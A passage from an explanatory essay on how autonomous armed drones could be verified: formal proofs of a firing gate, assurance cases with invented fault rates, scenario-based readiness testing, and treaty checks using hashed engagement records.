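$$\Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{Identified} \wedge \text{age of identification} \le \tau)$$

Here τ is the longest time allowed between the drone's last identification of the target and the shot. A model checker can establish that the drone never fires on an older identification. It can't establish whether the identification was good enough, which depends on the camera and the neural network, or whether the law allows a machine's identification to count as verification.

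Old information has been a problem in recent strikes too. During the US campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that the latest reporting indicates commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. By July, the Pentagon had not announced that its investigation was complete. If the reporting is right, a computer check on the age of the intelligence would have helped only if commanders could not bypass it.

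### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

Reviewers need to combine a proof about the gate with trials of the camera and measurements of delay. An assurance case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers begin with a main claim, such as "the patrol drone complies with its ROE on night patrols in this valley", and divide it into smaller claims until each one has evidence that a reviewer can examine.

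Here is a simple case for the drone, with invented figures for how often each kind of fault leads to a forbidden shot:

| Claim | Evidence | Forbidden shots if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The gate applies the five rules correctly | Tests only | 1 in 10,000 |
| The perception system identifies targets correctly | Field trials | 1 in 1,000 |
| The facts do not change before the shot | Measured delays | 1 in 2,000 |
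| The hardware carries out the gate's decisions | Stress tests | 1 in 100,000 |

If these are the only ways to get a forbidden shot, the overall rate can be no higher than the sum:

$$0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.00161$$

The total is about 16 forbidden shots in 10,000, which is a valid upper limit even if some faults occur together. If the engineers replace the tests of the gate with a complete proof, and its assumptions hold, the first figure falls to zero but the total falls by only 6 per cent, to 0.00151. Halving the rate of mistaken identifications instead would cut the total by 31 per cent.

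The sum is calculated as if faults were random, which undervalues the proof, because an enemy who discovers a bug in the gate can trigger it repeatedly. Still, a manufacturer that spends its whole budget on the gate's proof has probably spent it badly. Writing out the argument makes this easy to see. It also forces the engineers to list the assumption that every path to the weapon passes through the gate, which should be a separate claim.

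An assurance case can have strong evidence for every claim and still leave out a risk. The one above, for example, does not cover an officer entering the wrong coordinates for a hospital. Reviewers should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence, preferably with help from someone motivated to find flaws in the case.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure more systematically how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. It does this partly by generating many simulated variants of a scenario. Arkin, who led the work on the 2009 governor, and his colleagues have worked on readiness levels, which grade a system with a similar aim.

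Suppose evaluators test the drone on 1,000 variants of the convoy near the hospital, combining ten distances, five kinds of weather, four levels of traffic and five ways the crew might surrender. The drone behaves correctly in 980 of them, so it scores 98 per cent. But all 20 failures could be among the 200 variants in which the crew surrender without a white flag, a failure rate of one in ten. The average is the wrong figure to report for a rule that allows no exceptions. Evaluators could instead set the readiness level by the drone's worst result on any such rule, so that good navigation can't offset shooting people who surrender.

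A proof could replace some of these simulations. If engineers have proved that the gate enforces the safe distance for every position, evaluators don't need to try ten distances to look for errors in that calculation. They could spend the time testing more kinds of surrender, where no proof is available. They would still need to vary the distance in some runs, because the camera may work less well from further away.

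### Verifying a treaty

Diplomats use "verification" differently, to mean checking whether states comply with a treaty. A formal proof concerns one program, whereas a treaty inspector has to find out what a government has put into thousands of weapons, which the government may be trying to hide.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who campaign for limits on military robots, argues that it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode. A remotely controlled drone already has a camera, a computer and a weapon, so making it autonomous may take only a software update, which technicians can install after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can count missiles or measure launchers, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a pilot controls.

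Formal proof does less to solve this than one might hope. A government could show inspectors a program and a proof that it never fires without a human command:

$$\Box\,(\text{Release} \to \text{HumanCommand})$$

The inspectors could check the proof on their own computer in an afternoon. They would then know that this program has no autonomous mode, but not whether the drones run it or will still run it next month. A chip that accepts only the approved program would help if the inspectors could trust the chip. Governments would also have to reveal code that an enemy could search for weaknesses.

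ICRAC therefore proposes reviewing engagements after they happen. States would keep a record of each one as evidence that a person was in control. The record might include what the operator saw, the commands they sent, and the times of both.

These records can be useful even if a state keeps them secret. The state could run each one through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and send the code to an international body within minutes of the attack. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code. If another country later claimed that a drone had attacked on its own, the state could open the record to inspectors, who would compute the code again and compare it with the one sent after the attack.

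This would make it hard for a state to alter a record after an accusation. A state could still fake a record before sending the code, though a deadline of a few minutes leaves little time for a convincing forgery. It could also leave out an attack altogether, so inspectors would need independent evidence of attacks, from satellites or witnesses, to know which records to ask for. Under a loosely worded treaty, an operator could comply by pressing a button twice a second all night, so the drafters would need to specify how long an operator must have looked at the target, or how many attacks one person may approve in an hour.

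The Senate committee's draft would require US weapons to keep similar records, but for American officials rather than foreign inspectors. An American investigator with the right clearance could compare the gate's log with the orders for that night and find out whether a shot broke them. Treaty inspectors could use the same log to confirm that a person sent the command, but they could not tell whether it complied with the ROE if those stayed secret.
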